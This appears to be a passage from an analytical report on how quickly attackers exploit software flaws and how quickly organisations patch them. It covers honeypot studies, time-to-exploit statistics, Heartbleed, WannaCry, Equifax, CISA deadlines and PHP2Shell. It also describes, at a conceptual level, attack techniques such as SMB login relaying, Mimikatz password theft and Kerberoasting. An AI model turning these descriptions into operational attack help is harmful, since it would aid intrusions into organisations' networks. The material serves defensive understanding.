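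The stable total doesn't necessarily conflict with Kenna's fifteenfold difference, because the two studies compared different things. Mitra and Ransbotham compared two ways of announcing a flaw, and somebody may publish an exploit after either. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute compared flaws that had public exploits with flaws that had none. The announcement may mostly affect when attacks happen, and a working exploit may affect how many there are, but differences between the flaws themselves could explain much of the fifteenfold difference.

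An earlier study, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006), looked at patches as well as announcements. It used 14 honeypots to record attacks on 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities, in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Flaws published without a patch attracted 0.74 more attacks per machine per day than flaws that stayed secret. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 per day, but a regression that allowed for lasting differences between vulnerabilities linked such patches to 0.17 more attacks per day. The honeypots recorded attacks on only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few unusual ones may have determined whether patches appeared to increase or reduce attacks.

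Arora and colleagues also found that the first attack came on average 16 days after publication if a patch came out with the announcement, and 40 days after if it did not. They concluded that attackers learn from the patch how to exploit the flaw, which would mean that releasing a patch shortens the time defenders have to install it. Both delays are rough estimates, because the honeypots ran for just 58 days spread over more than a year and could have missed many first attacks.

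### How a two-day burst fits with months of attacks

Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute describe exploitation as a "slow burn", but their data also show early attacks like those in the honeypot study. For 17% of the attacked flaws, at least one organisation detected an attack on the first day that a signature was available. That day accounted for less than 0.2% of all attack activity in their two-year window, and most organisations that detected an attack on a flaw did so much later.

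In a hypothetical example, attackers use an exploit 100 times a day for two days, then twice a day until two years have passed. A chart of the first two months would show a spike followed by almost nothing. But the later days account for 1,456 attacks, 88% of the total, and half of all the attacks happen after the first ten months. An administrator who patched after a week would have been exposed during the spike but would still have avoided most of the attacks.

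The two data sets also cover different parts of such a curve. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier discarded clusters that were busiest long after a module's release, and their honeypots recorded only wide sweeps of the internet. Kenna's sensors were in the networks of real organisations for up to two years and recorded any attacker who reached them. The studies also cover different periods, so attackers' habits may have changed in between.

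A simple model by Arora and colleagues helps explain why both patterns occur. Let n be the share of machines that have a flaw and θ the share of those that their owners have patched. A break-in is worth ρ to the attacker and each attempt costs c. An attempt on a random machine then earns ρn(1 − θ) − c on average. If the attacker can make up to κ attempts and has to spend C₀ on getting a working exploit, attacking pays when

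C₀ < κ[ρn(1 − θ) − c]

A free exploit cuts C₀ to almost nothing for everyone on the same day. People who could not write the exploit, or did not think it worth the effort, can start at once. They also have a reason to hurry, because a machine that another attacker already controls is worth less. Arora and colleagues mention this but leave it out of the formula.

From then on C₀ hardly matters, and attacking pays as long as ρn(1 − θ) is greater than c. Automated attempts are very cheap. If a break-in is worth $10 and an attempt costs a tenth of a cent, attacks remain profitable until fewer than one machine in 10,000 is vulnerable. If 5% of machines had the flaw at first, owners would have to patch 99.8% of those machines to make attacks unprofitable. These figures are again invented, but they show why attacks can continue long after most people have installed the patch.

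### The fall in time-to-exploit

Since the honeypot study, the security industry has mostly measured attackers' speed by time-to-exploit. The most widely quoted figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which counts the days from a patch's release to the first known attack. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives averages of 63 days for 2018–19, 32 for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 for 2025, meaning that on average the first known attack came before the patch.

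Another series comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. According to its *Methodology*, the count starts when a flaw's record is published in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The site gives both a median and a mean that leaves out the most extreme 10% of cases.

| Year | Mandiant, mean (days) | Zero Day Clock, median (days) | Zero Day Clock, trimmed mean (days) |
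|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 (2018–19) | 771 | 830 |
| 2019 | 63 (2018–19) | 485 | 613 |
| 2020 | – | 231 | 487 |
| 2021 | 32 (2021–22) | 68 | 304 |
| 2022 | 32 (2021–22) | 68 | 263 |
| 2023 | 5 | 5.3 | 127 |
| 2024 | −1 | 0.5 | 53 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) | 0.0 | 21 |
| 2026 (to May) | – | 0.0 | 2.4 |

Both series fall steeply, but in 2018 administrators had two months according to one and more than two years according to the other. More than a decade earlier, honeypots had already recorded attacks within a day of an exploit's release. The honeypot study measured how fast the quickest attackers used a newly published exploit, whereas these two series also include flaws for which no exploit existed for months.

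They also include only flaws with a known attack, which make up about 1.5% of published vulnerabilities in the Zero Day Clock's data and 3.7% in Kenna's. An average of −7 days, meaning an attack a week before the patch, therefore describes only this small share and not the typical flaw, which has no recorded attack.

Zero-days have a large effect on Mandiant's average, which could not be negative without them. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers first used 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 sample before a patch existed, and the other 41 afterwards. If attackers always used zero-days 20 days before the patch and other flaws 40 days after it, raising the share of zero-days from 50% to 70% would lower the average from 10 days to −2, even though nobody had become quicker at using a published flaw. Mandiant said that in 2023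 zero-days became more common relative to other flaws, and that attacks on the other flaws also came sooner. Only the second change shortens the time that administrators have to install a patch.

Mandiant may also have become better at finding zero-days. It gave improved detection as one reason for the higher count, according to TechRadar's *Attackers are getting worryingly good at exploiting zero-days, Google Mandiant says*. Bilge and Dumitras had earlier used data from the security company Symantec to show that most zero-day attacks stayed hidden for a surprisingly long time. If investigators now discover attacks they would once have missed, the average will fall even if attackers behave as before. Attacks on zero-days are also not new, since the honeypots that Arora and colleagues used recorded attacks on unpublished flaws in 2002 and 2003.

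The dates are often uncertain too. Victims frequently don't disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter, so Mandiant had to estimate some dates, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. Mandiant therefore considered its figures conservative, meaning the first attacks may have come even earlier.

A mean can also be far from the typical case. If attackers exploit one flaw 100 days before its patch and nine others three days after theirs, the mean is about −7 days, even though nine of the ten patches came out before exploitation began. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, interprets Mandiant's figure as showing that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". The mean alone does not establish this, though the high share of zero-days in the 2023 sample makes it plausible for the flaws Mandiant tracks.

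Attackers may keep exploiting a flaw after it is patched, even if the first attack came before the patch. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers use most often in 2025 were all zero-days. At least two groups attacked one of them, in Microsoft's SharePoint server software, before there was a patch, and three more attacked it after Microsoft released patches in late July. Several espionage groups likewise attacked a flaw in SAP's business software only after SAP had patched it in April. How quickly an organisation installed the patch still mattered for all these later attacks, but time-to-exploit doesn't count them because it measures only the time to the first attack.

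### Will it fall to one minute?

The Zero Day Clock is known mainly for its forecast that the average time from disclosure to attack will fall to one minute in 2027. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports this forecast, along with the Clock's estimates of a week for 2025 and a day for 2026. If the forecast were right, patching could no longer prevent the first attacks on any flaw that attackers wanted to use.

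The forecast depends on the early years, for which the data are weakest. One of the Clock's main sources is a catalogue of exploited flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, started only in November 2021, so an older flaw could be added years after it was first attacked. If the Clock had dated every attack on an older flaw to the day the catalogue opened, the median would fall by about 365 days with each year of publication, even if attackers got no faster. The median actually fell by 286, 254 and 163 days in successive years from 2018 to 2021. Attackers may have sped up somewhat, but late records could account for much of the fall.

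To reduce this problem, the Clock uses earlier dates from a database of exploit code for older flaws. But those dates show when code was published, not when it was used in an attack, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had to correct their own results after confusing the two.

The comparison is also distorted because older flaws have been observed for longer. A flaw published in 2018 has had eight years to be attacked for the first time, so a delay of 2,000 days is possible. When the Clock's figures were checked on 11 May 2026, no flaw published that year could have had a delay of more than about 130 days. The 2026 entry is also based on only 44 flaws. Counting only attacks within four months of a flaw's publication, for every year, would make the comparison much fairer.

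In *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026) raises similar objections to the early data and adds others. The site gave two definitions of time-to-exploit, one ending with a confirmed attack and the other with an available exploit. A CVE record can also appear long after the flaw was disclosed. One Sendmail flaw disclosed in 1983 has a CVE number from 1999. If attackers start using a flaw after its disclosure but before its CVE record appears, the site will count it as a zero-day.

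For 2024, the Clock had 320 zero-days and VulnDB, a commercial database, had 89. Jericho works on VulnDB, so he has an interest in showing that free data are worse, but the Clock's own rules support the criticism. They count a flaw as a zero-day if the first known attack came on the day of publication, even if a patch already existed. WithSecure's *Time to next exploit* (2025) points out that neither CISA's catalogue nor the CVE list records whether a flaw was a zero-day, so anyone who relies on them has to infer it from dates.

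Attackers have probably still become faster. Rapid7 (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. That time depends on how fast CISA lists a flaw as well as how fast attackers use it, and Rapid7 sells security products. But the comparison covers two recent years, when the catalogue was well established, so it avoids the worst of the early gaps. The drop of 3.5 days is much smaller than the Clock's drop from years to hours.

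An earlier account of the method on the Zero Day Clock site describes how it made its forecasts. It fitted an exponential curve to the yearly medians,

T(year) = a · e^(−b(year − 2018))

where a is the starting value and b sets how fast the curve falls. Such a curve drops by the same proportion every year, so it will predict an hour, a minute and eventually a second if anyone extends it far enough. If late records have made the 2018 median too high, b will probably be too large and each milestone will come too early. The 2026 check found that the current model matches past values very closely. A close match to nine yearly values that share the same bias is no evidence that the curve will continue.

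The published figures are also inconsistent. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* gave the 2021 median as 84 days, while the later table gives 68. In March 2026, Jericho questioned a forecast of one minute in 2028, but by November the forecast year was 2027. Infosecurity Magazine gives a week for 2025, while the table gives a median of zero and a mean of 21 days.

Individual attacks can come within minutes. The first reported attempts to use the PHP2Shell flaw in October 2026 came 19 minutes after its disclosure. But the Clock's data could not confirm an average of one minute across all exploited flaws, because some of its sources record only the date of an attack. When that date matches the publication date, the Clock records a delay of zero, even if the attackers took twelve hours.

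## How long did it take to install the fixes?

The damage from a quick attack depends on how many machines are still unpatched when the attack begins. Researchers have measured the number of unpatched machines for more than twenty years, but they counted different machines and began timing on different days.

### From web servers to personal computers

Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh had no counts of patched machines when they wrote *Windows of Vulnerability* (2000). They inferred that administrators patched slowly from the fact that break-ins continued long after a fix existed, for more than two and a half years in the case of phf.

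Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, measured how quickly administrators patched OpenSSL, a free software library that many websites use for encryption. In July 2002 its developers announced several buffer overflows and published a fix. Rescorla immediately identified a set of vulnerable servers and probed them regularly over the following weeks. After two weeks more than two thirds were still vulnerable, which would mean a half-life of at least 24 days if administrators had fixed the same fraction of the remaining servers every day. They actually patched in two waves, the first after the announcement and the second in September, when a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, began to exploit one of the flaws. Many administrators who had ignored the announcement installed the patch only then.

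Qualys, a company that scans its customers' networks for vulnerabilities, made the half-life a standard measure. In the first edition of *The Laws of Vulnerabilities* (2003), its chief technology officer Gerhard Eschelbeck put the half-life of critical flaws at 30 days. The 2004 edition gave 21 days for machines that outsiders could reach from the internet and 62 for internal ones, and the 2005 edition gave 19 and 48. The 2009 edition gave a single figure of 29.5 days, which is close to the 2003 figure but also compatible with no change since 2005. If half of the machines had a half-life of 19 days and the other half 48, the half-life of the whole group would be about 29 days.

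Network scans reveal little about the browsers and document readers on people's own computers. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson, Bilge and colleagues (2015) studied 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular programs of this kind, using data that the security company Symantec had collected from 8.4 million machines over five years. By the time somebody released an exploit, users had typically patched at most 14% of the vulnerable machines. Eighty of the vulnerabilities were in code shared by two programs, and the two patches came out up to 118 days apart, with a median of 11. A user who had promptly updated one program could still be attacked through the other.

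### Heartbleed

Researchers have measured the repair of Heartbleed, also a flaw in OpenSSL, more closely than that of any other flaw. Heartbleed let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. OpenSSL's developers announced it on 7 April 2014 and released a corrected version the same day. The flaw was in a function that keeps a connection alive by having one side send a short message and the other return it. OpenSSL did not check that the message was as long as the sender claimed, so a sender who overstated the length could also get back whatever lay next to the message in memory. That might include the server's private key, which a website uses to prove its identity.

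Because the theft of a key left no trace, administrators who installed the patch also had to create a new key, obtain a new certificate (the file used to verify who owns the key) and revoke the old certificate.

Attacks started 21.5 hours after the announcement, according to Dumitraș (2014). The 500 most visited websites had all patched within 48 hours. Kudelski Security (2014) then scanned the whole internet daily from Thursday 10 April to Sunday 13 April. The number of vulnerable web servers fell from 1.76 million to 1.47 million over those four days, but the daily decline slowed from 9.3% to 6.1% and then 2.4%.

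The weekend may explain some of this slowdown, but patching did not pick up again for long. After nearly two weeks, Newsy reported, a test by the security firm Sucuri found that none of the 1,000 most visited sites were vulnerable, compared with about 0.5% of the top 10,000 and 2% of the top million. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) found that patching levelled off at about this point. Among the top million sites, 3% of those that used encryption were still vulnerable almost two months after the announcement. Sucuri's 2% was a share of all sites, including those without encryption, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the problem had grown.

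Some of the remaining administrators apparently did not know they had a problem. In an experiment with 150,000 vulnerable machines, Durumeric and colleagues found that operators they had notified patched at a rate nearly 50% higher than those they had not yet contacted. Other administrators had no patch to install. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, a paper on organisations that lag behind in security, describe how makers of firewalls and industrial control systems had built OpenSSL into their products. Customers had to wait weeks for the maker to rebuild and test its own software, and if the maker had gone out of business, they never got a patch.

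Sites replaced their certificates much more slowly than they patched, so a count of patched servers overstates how many had finished the repair. Fewer than a quarter of the top million sites replaced their certificates in the first week. Of the sites that were still vulnerable after 48 hours, only 10% did so within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old private key, which made the new certificate useless. Dumitraș and colleagues looked at all the certificates that Heartbleed might have compromised, including those of sites that patched quickly. Three weeks after the announcement, owners had not replaced 73% of them and had not revoked 87%. Administrators could often install the patch with a single automatic update, but to revoke a certificate they had to ask the company that issued it, where a person might then review the request.

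### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue is an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows' file-sharing service. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept the flaw secret for years and warned Microsoft only after hackers had obtained the exploit. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and on 12 May an attack program named WannaCry began using it. WannaCry encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and spread by itself to other machines on the network.

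Administrators thus had 31 days to install the patch before the exploit became public, and 59 days before the attack. The UK's National Audit Office (2017) reports in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* that the health service's technology arm sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April telling hospitals and other organisations to patch. The attack still disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. Worldwide, it infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, though Murphy and Stone put the ransom payments at about $250,000.

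Microsoft had released patches for every supported version of Windows two months before the WannaCry attack. Murphy and Stone therefore object that calling EternalBlue, the exploit WannaCry used, a "zero-day" obscures why WannaCry could spread. EternalBlue is often called that because the NSA may have used it before there was a patch. Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP for the general public, and published an XP patch for everyone only once the attack had begun.

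WannaCry slowed down mainly because a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found a way to switch it off, so the length of the outbreak doesn't show how fast administrators patched. TechCrunch's *Two years after WannaCry, a million computers remain at risk* (2019) cited data from the search engine Shodan that put the number of machines on the internet still vulnerable to the leaked NSA exploits at up to 1.7 million. Calculating a half-life would also require a comparable count from March 2017. The Shodan figure leaves out machines inside company networks, which Shodan cannot reach but a worm can once it has infected one computer there.

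### Firms that expect to be left alone

Murphy and Stone argue that such delays at many organisations reflect a fairly sensible calculation rather than carelessness. They call these "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. Such organisations far outnumber skilled attackers, so most are never seriously attacked, and a year without an attack gives managers no reason to spend more.

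The calculation can be written as a simple rule. If faster patching costs C a year, a break-in costs the company L, and faster patching lowers the yearly chance of a break-in by Δp, it pays when

Δp × L > C

Suppose that faster patching costs a company £50,000 a year and a break-in would cost it £1 million. The company gains only if patching lowers the annual chance of a break-in by more than 5 percentage points. If its managers believe that the chance is only 2% without faster patching, they won't pay for it. But a break-in may also cost customers £4 million, for instance through stolen card details. If their losses are counted too, a reduction of 1 percentage point would cover the cost. Murphy and Stone stress that companies seldom have to pay for such losses, so they can spend too little from society's point of view even if they judge their own risk correctly.

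Murphy and Stone's evidence for the underinvestment comes mostly from surveys. The UK government found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Other research shows that companies tend to raise security spending sharply after a successful attack. These findings fit the argument but don't establish the motive, which Murphy and Stone offer only as a plausible explanation. Most British businesses have fewer than ten employees, and many of those may have no written policy on updates because their computers install them automatically.

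Their main case, the credit agency Equifax, fits the argument less well than the surveys do. On 6 March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a toolkit for building websites, announced a critical flaw. The Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax, which started patching immediately and finished within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May, and Equifax did not shut it down until 30 July. By then the attackers had taken the records of about 148 million Americans.

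Equifax had good reason to expect an attack, since its competitor Experian had suffered one of similar size a few years before. Its internal auditors had also told it to keep an accurate inventory of its systems and to automate patching, but it had not finished doing so. Equifax therefore seems to have failed mostly because it was badly organised, which Murphy and Stone accept as a second cause of slow patching. Average patching times can also reveal little about risk. Equifax fixed nearly all of its affected systems within a few days, so it would have looked fast in almost any statistic on patching times.

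A worm also changes the calculation for small firms. Attackers who choose their victims may overlook a firm with little worth stealing, but WannaCry tried to infect every machine it could reach. Murphy and Stone predict that AI will have a similar effect on ordinary attacks, by making each one so cheap that obscure firms become worth attacking. If attacks did become common, the rule above implies that firms that were right to wait when attacks were rare would be wrong to keep waiting.

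### Automatic updates

Users don't have to make this calculation if their software updates itself. Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Browser Security*, used records of visits to Google's websites to measure how soon people ran the newest version of their browser. Google's Chrome installed updates without asking, and 97% of its active users had the new version within 21 days of a release. The share was 85% for Firefox, which asked first, 53% for Apple's Safari, and 24% for Opera, whose users had to download and install the new version themselves. The simple half-life formula gives about 4 days for Chrome and 53 for Opera.

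Duebendorfer worked for Google, which had an interest in promoting Chrome, and people who choose different browsers may also differ in how careful they are. Still, the gap between Chrome and Opera is probably too large for that to explain. Among the ten programs that Nappa and colleagues later studied, those with an automatic update mechanism also had clearly lower median patching times.

Servers and business systems have benefited less from this, because their administrators often want to test a patch before installing it on important systems. This caution is also why governments have tried to speed up patching with deadlines.

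### Deadlines for US agencies

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can order federal civilian agencies to fix vulnerabilities. In 2019 it gave them 15 days to fix critical flaws on machines reachable from the internet and 30 days for the next most serious class. A 2021 order usually allowed two weeks for each new entry in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek notes there was no penalty for missing a deadline.

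*KEV Catalog Reaches 1000, What Does That Mean and What Have We Learned* (CISA, 2023) reports that agencies fixed flaws in the catalogue nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing machines. This suggests that the deadlines helped, although flaws that attackers are known to use would get more attention even without a deadline. CISA was also assessing its own programme, and these figures don't show how often agencies met the deadlines.

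On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced both orders with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. Its deadline for fixing a flaw depends on whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can fully automate its exploitation, and how much control they would gain. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026) reports that agencies have three days to fix flaws that meet all four criteria, and must also check whether anyone broke in before the patch. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) says that three criteria are enough, and that federal deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks. Agencies may leave many low-risk flaws until the next system upgrade. They have until 7 December, 180 days after the order, to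 comply, and FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, has given cloud providers the same date to adopt matching rules.

CISA (2026) said it made the change partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. Its officials think the deadline is realistic because few flaws fall under it. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws did, and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

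A rough calculation supports his doubts. Abbasi (2026) reports in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that Qualys's customers took a median of nine days to fix a known exploited flaw after detecting it. With a half-life of nine days, only 21% of machines would have the patch after three days. To patch 95% in that time, agencies would need a half-life of about 17 hours. They might still manage that for 1% of their flaws if they put off the rest, as the directive allows.

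### PHP2Shell

An early test came in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. PHP's developers released patches on 21 October, and CISA urged everyone to install them that day. But according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* (2026), CISA did not add the flaws to its catalogue until 26 October, with a deadline of 29 October. Federal agencies so had eight days from the patch, even though the limit was three. The required check for earlier break-ins was also sensible, because Amazon's honeypots had recorded attempts to use the flaws four days before the patches came out, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026).

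The number of agencies that met the deadline is not yet public, but the security company Censys tracked PHP updates across the internet. Administrators updated about 4.3 million services on each of 22 and 23 October. The daily number had dropped to about 346,000 by the morning of 26 October, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026). By then, administrators had fixed 9.9 million (23%) of the 42.3 million vulnerable services Censys had seen in total. By 30 October, they had fixed 12.4 million and 29.6 million were left, according to Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026).

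This is slow overall, but about 24 million of the services ran PHP 8.1 or older, for which the developers offered no finished update. At best, administrators could get corrected source code and build it in themselves. Among services running a supported version, about 11 million were safe on 26 October and 8.8 million were not, so more than half had the fix within five days. For the newest version, PHP 8.5, the share was almost 75%. Most of the remaining exposure came from owners who had not moved to a newer version years earlier and could not catch up in a week.

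All these numbers are uncertain because Censys relied on the version each service reports. More than half of all PHP services report no version, and some suppliers repair an old version without changing its number, so Censys counted some safe machines as vulnerable. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) found only a handful of confirmed break-ins three weeks after the patch, partly because attackers had to adapt the exploit to each kind of server. Owners who did nothing have mostly avoided harm so far, and according to Murphy and Stone, firms learn to patch late from such experiences.

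### Has patching become faster?

Verizon, a US telecoms company, publishes the most widely quoted figures on patching in its yearly Data Breach Investigations Report. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that in 2025 the median time to fully patch a flaw known to be exploited was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, and that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of such flaws, down from 38%. The sample covered 13,000 organisations. Verizon (2026) also found that exploited vulnerabilities were the starting point for 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time. AI-found flaws are unlikely to explain the slower patching, because the data predate the newest models.

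If organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws by the end of the period, they could not have fixed half of them by day 43. The 43-day median must therefore leave out the unfinished cases, and the median for all cases is longer.

Abbasi, who works for Qualys, one of the companies that supplied Verizon with data, reports that the median time from detection to fix held steady at nine days. This doesn't contradict the rise from 32 to 43, because Qualys counts each affected machine separately and Verizon's figure covers the time until the whole organisation is done. If an organisation has n affected machines and each is fixed independently with half-life h, the last one is fixed after an average of

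T(n) = (h / ln 2) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

With a half-life of nine days, an organisation would take about 32 days on average to fix all of six machines and 43 days to fix all of fifteen. So an organisation with more machines to fix would finish later, even if it fixed each one as quickly as before.

Abbasi thinks this is roughly what happened. The number of cases in Qualys's data, each a known exploited flaw on a particular machine, grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, and organisations fixed more of them than ever. Some of the growth could be due to Qualys scanning more machines, in which case the load on each organisation grew less than the total.

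In the same data, 45% of cases in the first year were still open 28 days after CISA had listed the flaw (calculated from 31 million of 68.7 million). That share had fallen to 27% by 2024 but rose to 35% in 2025, about the level of 2023. The 35% includes cases with no near-term prospect of a fix under current practices, which made up 9% of all 2025 cases. Verizon suggests that these numbers may reflect a "speed of light", a limit on how fast any process that depends on human approval can go. Abbasi agrees and concludes that only automatic repair, a kind of product Qualys sells, will help. The improvement up to 2024 is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit, though organisations may have reached one that year and then had too much to do.

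| Year of data | What researchers followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Web servers with the OpenSSL overflows | More than two thirds open after 2 weeks |
| 2003 | Critical flaws, Qualys customers | Half fixed in 30 days |
| 2005 | The same, internet-facing and internal machines | Half fixed in 19 and 48 days |
| 2009 (report) | The same, single figure | Half fixed in 29.5 days |
| 2014 | Heartbleed, popular sites with encryption | 3% open after almost 2 months |
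| 2022–23 | Known exploited flaws, Verizon's 2024 report | Half fixed in 55 days |
| 2024 | Known exploited flaws, Qualys data | 27% open 28 days after listing |
| 2025 | The same | 35% open 28 days after listing |
| 2025 | Known exploited flaws, whole organisations, Verizon's 2026 report | Fully fixed in a median of 43 days, unfinished cases left out |
| 2026 | PHP2Shell, services that show their version | About 70% open after 9 days |

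The table doesn't show that patching has become faster or slower over the long run. Qualys's half-lives fell between 2003 and 2005, and its customers got faster again up to 2024, but neither gain clearly lasted. The Cyentia Institute and Empirical Security found half-lives of 90 to 159 days, longer than any in the table, but those figures cover all kinds of flaws, including many that nobody was in a hurry to fix. Even within one analysis, half-lives ranged from about 22 days for some vendors' products to more than 900 days for others.

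Even figures for the same flaws in the same years can differ. Verizon's 2024 report found that organisations needed 55 days to fix half of the known exploited flaws. In the Qualys data for roughly the same period, they had fixed more than half within 28 days. Verizon counted from when a patch became available, while Qualys counted from when CISA listed the flaw. The listing often comes later, so some owners had already installed the patch when Qualys's count began. If CISA began listing flaws sooner, patching would appear slower in the Qualys data even if administrators worked at the same speed.

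## How long did it take to stop a technique instead of a single flaw?

On 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, an attack program named NotPetya spread through company networks. Like WannaCry, it used EternalBlue, but it also took passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others. This let it reach machines that already had Microsoft's patch for EternalBlue. No single patch could stop the password theft, because it relied on how Windows handled log-ins.

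Stopping a technique like this usually means changing how a product works. The maker may first release a partial fix, then offer full protection as an option, and only years later turn it on for everyone.

### Relaying a log-in

Sir Dystic, a member of the hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow, released SMBRelay in March 2001. Windows computers share files through a protocol called SMB, and at that time they usually logged in to each other with NTLM, which lets a computer prove that it knows a password without sending it. SMBRelay automated an attack in which the attacker relays login messages between two computers. The attacker could then log in as the victim without learning the password.

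A defence called SMB signing already existed. It signs each message with a key that the attacker in the middle does not have, so the attacker can't use the relayed log-in. Ned Pyle, who runs Microsoft's work on SMB, writes that every version of Windows back to Windows NT supports signing. But most customers could not turn it on in 2001, according to *MS08-068 and SMBRelay* (Budd, 2008). Budd, who worked at Microsoft's security response centre at the time, explains that changing the log-in itself would have broken nearly all network applications and, for example, stopped Outlook 2000 from fetching mail from an Exchange 2000 server.

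Microsoft made small improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2 and Windows Vista, then released a patch in November 2008, more than seven and a half years after the tool came out. Redmond Channel Partner's *SMB Exploit Took 7 Years To Fix, Security Pros Say* (2008) quotes a specialist who tested the patch and confirmed that it blocked the 2001 attack. He pointed out that attackers had working exploit code that whole time.

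The patch only stopped attackers from sending a log-in back to the machine it came from. They could still relay it to a third machine, and the tools for doing so improved. ADSecurity's *The History of Active Directory Security* (2025), a timeline of attacks on Windows networks, lists a new relay tool in 2017 and the program PetitPotam in 2021. PetitPotam could make a Windows machine start a log-in, so attackers no longer had to wait for one.

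Microsoft began to require signing by default in test versions of Windows in June 2023. The first finished product to require it by default was Windows 11 24H2 in October 2024, 23 and a half years after SMBRelay. Microsoft's *SMB security hardening* says that Windows Server 2025 also requires signing for both inbound and outbound connections, but Microsoft's *SMB security hardening in Windows Server 2025 & Windows 11* mentions only outbound connections for the server version. The difference matters because a server that accepts unsigned connections can still be the target of a relayed log-in.

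### Stealing and guessing Windows passwords

Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, released Mimikatz in May 2011. Windows kept the passwords of logged-in users in memory so that users didn't have to retype them, and Mimikatz extracted those passwords automatically. Delpy had told Microsoft about the problem, and Microsoft replied that an attacker would already need control of the computer. But if an administrator of the whole network had logged in to that computer, the attacker could control every other machine using that person's password. Intruders used Mimikatz within months, in the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates.

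Windows 8.1, released in October 2013, stopped keeping readable passwords in memory by default. It still kept hashes, scrambled forms of the passwords that Windows accepts in their place. Attackers had known how to log in with a stolen hash since 1997. Credential Guard, which moves these secrets to a protected area that even the computer's administrator can't read, first appeared as an option in Windows 10 Enterprise and Windows Server 2016, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft Windows Credential Guard*. Microsoft turned it on by default in Windows 11 22H2 in September 2022, more than eleven years after Mimikatz came out. A Microsoft event page (Poulsen, 2022) lists LSA protection, another safeguard against password theft, as on by default in the same version.

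Microsoft's *Credential Guard overview* lists Credential Guard as on by default only for computers with suitable hardware and an Enterprise or Education licence, although TechTarget describes it as on by default in all systems with that version. A small firm that runs Windows Pro normally doesn't get it. Credential Guard also stays off after the upgrade if an administrator had explicitly disabled it earlier.

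Credential Guard does not protect the central database that stores the password hashes of everyone on a company's network. Since August 2015, Mimikatz has been able to request hashes from that database over the network, so an attacker who gains enough privileges can still use the tool to get around Credential Guard. Microsoft warns that persistent attackers will probably move to other techniques.

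Kerberoasting is a way to guess the passwords of service accounts on Windows networks. These networks mostly handle log-ins with Kerberos, in which a central server, the domain controller, gives users tickets for services such as databases. Each ticket is encrypted with a key derived from the password of the service's account. Any user can request a ticket and test password guesses against it offline, without making further log-in attempts that an administrator might notice. In September 2014, Tim Medin released Kerberoast, a tool that automated these steps.

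Guessing is much faster if the ticket uses RC4, an old cipher. Suppose the newer cipher, AES, makes each guess a thousand times slower. A password an attacker could find in a day with RC4 would then take almost three years, but one that took a second would take only 17 minutes. Retiring RC4 therefore protects services with fairly strong passwords but leaves those with very weak ones easy to break into.

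AES has been available in Windows since Server 2008, six years before Kerberoast, as Microsoft's *Beyond RC4 for Windows authentication* (2025) notes. In that post, Microsoft announced that domain controllers would stop assuming a service accepts RC4. According to Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026), updates from 13 January 2026 warned administrators about services that still needed RC4, updates from 14 April changed the default to AES, and updates from July removed the option to go back to warnings only. Microsoft's *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026) confirms that the last step began on 14 July.

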